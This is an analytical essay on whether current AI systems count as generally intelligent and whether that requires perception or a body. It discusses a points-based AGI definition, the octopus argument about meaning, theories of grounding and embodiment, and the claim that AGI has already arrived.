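*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten domains is worth ten points, and only a score of 100 counts as AGI. This lets anyone who disputes the verdict say exactly which ability or weight they disagree with.

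| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
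| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Perfect sight and hearing would add 6 + 4 = 10 points, which would raise GPT-5 from 57 to 67. Perception also affects two other domains:

- Working memory includes tasks such as comparing two short tunes and answering questions about a film. GPT-5 lacks six points on tasks that involve sound, pictures or both. With these, it would reach 73.
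- GPT-5 got no points on seven of the ten speed tests, partly because it is slow with images and sound. If better perception fixed all seven, it would reach 80.

Even on this generous estimate, GPT-5 falls 20 points short. Ten of those points are for storing new long-term memories, and another four are for not making up facts. This definition of AGI requires good perception, but good perception alone would not have made GPT-5 an AGI. The project's website lists no newer model. Vision and voice have both improved since GPT-5, so a current chatbot would probably start from a higher score and gain less from perfect senses.

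The framework has no separate domain for social ability, and GPT-5 already had most of the points for it. It got full marks for theory of mind, which the framework illustrates with a written question about whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy. It also got full marks for common sense, which Hendrycks and colleagues take to include cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel. Recognising emotion in faces makes up a small part of the vision score, and conversing without long delays or interruptions a small part of the hearing score. A chatbot could therefore miss the tears of the woman with the wedding speech and lose hardly any points. The definition may give so little weight to dealing with people because it is based on intelligence tests, which people usually take alone.

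The choice of domains is also debatable. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the psychological theory has six more domains, including touch, smell and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors. But they gave sight and hearing 20 points, and they don't explain why recognising a shape by eye counts as a mental ability but recognising it by touch does not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, the choice of tests, weights and pass mark was specific to this definition and needs its own defence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, but different weights would not have changed the verdict on GPT-5, because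 it scored zero on long-term memory storage.

A more serious objection is that a blind professor could score at most 86, because she would lose all ten points for vision and four for visual working memory, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are describing the breadth a machine needs to match educated adults, not testing individual people. That is fair, but it limits what the score can show, since a chatbot with poor vision may still be intelligent even though it doesn't fully match people.

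### Proofs and pictures

Judged by their ability to solve hard problems, AI systems already outperform nearly everyone in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that in large collections the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements exceed his limit.

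Two months later, the best public model in the ActiveVision test solved about a tenth of the picture puzzles without tools, while people solved nearly all of them. The published scores don't include the model that found the proof, so it may see better than the public ones. GPT-5 shows a similar contrast within a single model, though with much easier mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it ten out of ten for mathematics and zero out of two for visual reasoning, which includes picturing how a shape looks when rotated or how a flat pattern folds into a cube.

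This is good evidence that a system can do advanced abstract reasoning without seeing as well as a person, but it doesn't show that such reasoning needs no perception. OpenAI's model may have learned from images as well as text, and people who could see and draw diagrams wrote much of the mathematics it learned from. A stronger test would give the same unsolved problems to matched models trained with and without images.

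Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a system with poor senses. The statement of Erdős's problem contains everything a solver needs to know about the situation, and other people can check each step of the proof. Someone trying to work out why a friend has gone quiet has neither advantage, so a proof is little evidence of how well a system would handle that task.

Someone who judges intelligence by the ability to solve hard problems can accept this. A brilliant mathematician who never notices other people's moods is still intelligent, but can also find the way out of a building and tell which cable leads to the lamp. Without similar evidence about the machine, the proof shows great ability in one field but doesn't establish whether the machine has general ability.

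### Do the words refer to anything?

A system could write a correct proof about points without its words being about anything, if meaning requires more than the right output. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, however much text it receives. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across or achieve. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is the relation

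M ⊆ E × I

This relation pairs each expression e with the intents i that it can evoke. Understanding someone means working out i from e. For example, "Open the window!" expresses an intent about an actual window. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn which intents go with which expressions.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope"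 refer to. It replies with vague praise, and she assumes it understood. When a bear later chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that later models often give plausible answers to such questions. So Bender and Koller's prediction that a text-only system would eventually give itself away has held up poorly. Their claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction, because even if the octopus fooled the islander forever, they could say that she was supplying all the meaning.

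The octopus story fits a chatbot trained on images less well, because a chatbot with a camera can pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which the octopus couldn't do. But a picture of a coconut doesn't show what someone wants when she mentions one. Bender and Koller think that, besides perception, a system needs experience of dealing with people and a way to form and test guesses about their intents, as listeners do when they ask "Do you mean this one?"

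Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither is essential. They separate five relations that researchers call grounding:

| Kind | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's internal representations of how dogs look, sound or feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
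| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They consider only referential grounding essential to Harnad's problem, which is how a system's states can be about the world without a person interpreting them. Connecting the word "dog" to an internal picture of a dog links two representations but doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. Adding images is therefore not enough to ground the word.

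They also think images are unnecessary, because a system's internal state can refer to something if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training or evolution must have preserved the state because this information helped the system succeed. Text can supply the information, because people who have seen dogs write about dogs. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way. Further training for factual accuracy can satisfy the second condition, since it favours internal states that help the model give true answers.

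Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models trained only to predict text. Their best example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers found that such models can encode the positions of the pieces and that these internal records affect the models' output. This supports the idea that prediction can produce states that track something beyond the sequence of moves. But a game has exact rules and a small board, so it is much easier to track than a conversation about dogs.

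Both sides accept that a text-only model has never encountered a coconut. They disagree about whether other people's words, combined with training that rewards true answers, can connect one of its internal states to coconuts. Suppose the islander rates the octopus's advice by whether her catapult works. Over time, the octopus keeps the internal patterns that track rope strength and coconut weight, because they earn good ratings. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, those patterns now refer to rope and coconuts. Bender and Koller could reply that the ratings are just more signals on the cable.

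That reply is hard to defend without also denying that people can refer to quarks. But people learn about quarks after years of seeing and handling other things, whereas a text-only model depends on people's reports for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this difference is substantial. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

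The two sides also mean different things by "meaning". Bender and Koller are concerned with understanding a speaker's intent, while Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a system's internal states can be about things. They say they are not claiming that this gives the system a mind or an understanding of language. In a comment on their later blog post about the paper, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. His objection is a good reason not to infer understanding from reference, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't make that inference.

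Their blog post also explains that perception could help if it is part of a model's training. Developers train some newer robot models on images, language, body positions and actions together. Training can then preserve a visual state because that state helps the robot act successfully, and reference requires this kind of history. Attaching a robot body to a finished language model would not create that history.

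Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026), in *The Post-Turing Condition*, take a more social view of meaning. They accept that language models can produce formal reasoning and mathematics, but argue that meaning arises only between people who attend to the same thing and can disagree about it. On this view, a chatbot with perfect senses would still not take part. But a user can already argue with a chatbot over what a line in a speech implies, and the chatbot may hold its ground. Jelinek and colleagues would say that it only imitates disagreement, though they don't propose a test to tell the imitation from real disagreement.

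### Does intelligence need a living body?

In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that models need two kinds of embodiment to reason and generalise as people do. External embodiment means perceiving and acting in a physical or virtual environment. Internal embodiment means continuously tracking and regulating one's own condition, as a body does with its temperature and blood sugar. They argue that signals from inside the body have an importance that sound and video lack, because an animal has to keep these internal variables within narrow limits to stay alive.

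In one example from Kadambi and colleagues, someone at dinner asks "Where is the salt?" Another guest has a sense of where the salt is and how to grasp it, and realises that the speaker wants it passed. The researchers say that current models have none of these representations. That claim is too strong, since GPT-4 did better than people at interpreting hints in experiments by Strachan and colleagues. A text-only chatbot can tell that the question is a request, though it can't see where the salt is or pass it.

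Kadambi and colleagues' visual example is a point-light display, which shows a person as about a dozen dots at the joints. People easily recognise the figure, but Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with an upright figure but failed when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees. They attribute the human ability to people's experience of their own bodies, but they also say that newborns, who have little experience of moving around, can recognise the figures. Gemini also improved without acquiring a body, so its errors look more like a weakness in vision than evidence that a body is necessary.

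Their argument about motivation is more persuasive. They cite experiments in which artificial agents helped one another only when the researchers made one agent's internal state affect the other's. This addresses Browning and LeCun's complaint that chatbots don't care how people react. However, an agent that helps because its own score would otherwise fall may only be responding to incentives.

Kadambi and colleagues propose testing internal embodiment with a simulated agent whose energy and temperature change over time. The agent would have to rest or look for food, even when this conflicted with its assigned task. They also suggest testing whether agents share resources with others in distress. These would be useful tests of behaviour, but a fairly simple program could keep a few numbers within limits, so success would not by itself be evidence of intelligence.

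Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks took the opposite view in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They point out that people judge each other's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they think the same standard should apply to machines.

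Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The lowest is adequate conversation, and the next is expert work, such as performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it. They concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture three months later strengthens the case at the expert level, whether or not it counts as revolutionary.

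They use three examples to argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. Hawking's case is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move one's limbs, but it provides little evidence about perception, because he could see and hear and had moved around normally when he was young.

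In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner adds that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals throughout his life. Conner also thinks the four misrepresent the case for embodiment. Few experts believe intelligence requires a human body, but they do think a system must respond and adapt to feedback from its surroundings. A full-duplex chatbot with a camera can do some of this without limbs, so on this version of the argument, better perception could change the verdict.

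Daniel Story, another commenter, finds the four inconsistent because the definition refers to the tasks humans can do, yet they call it human-centred bias to include tasks that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises them for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable. The same problem arises with vision. Tracing a line or comparing two shapes is a cognitive task on any ordinary reading, and public models were still bad at many such tasks in July 2026. The four can say "almost all" only if they give these failures little weight.

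The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects judging intelligence by output, because how a system produces its answers matters. In principle, an enormous table listing a reply to every possible message could hold a perfect conversation, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. This is a sound objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. It is weaker as an explanation of current models, because the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture could not have looked up a person's answer when nobody had one yet.

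### What would change each verdict?

In the table, "neither" means that a system's verdict would stay the same even if it could see, hear and read people perfectly.

| Position | Which improvement could change the verdict? | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| A full profile of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Perception, but only if memory and other weak domains also improved | A system scores 100 but fails at ordinary mental work that educated adults manage |
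| Success on hard problems | Neither | Systems that solve open problems fail when someone slightly changes an easy one |
| Meaning as communicative intent (Bender and Koller) | Both together | A text-only system reliably works out what people mean in practical situations unlike any in its training text |
| Meaning as reference (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Neither, since text-only models can already qualify | Changing the internal states that supposedly track facts makes no difference to a model's answers |
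| Internal and external embodiment (Kadambi and colleagues) | Neither without regulation of internal states | A system with no such regulation matches people at physical and social tasks in unfamiliar settings |
| General intelligence without a body (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) | Neither, since the verdict is already yes | Leading models keep failing a wide range of mental tasks that most people find easy |
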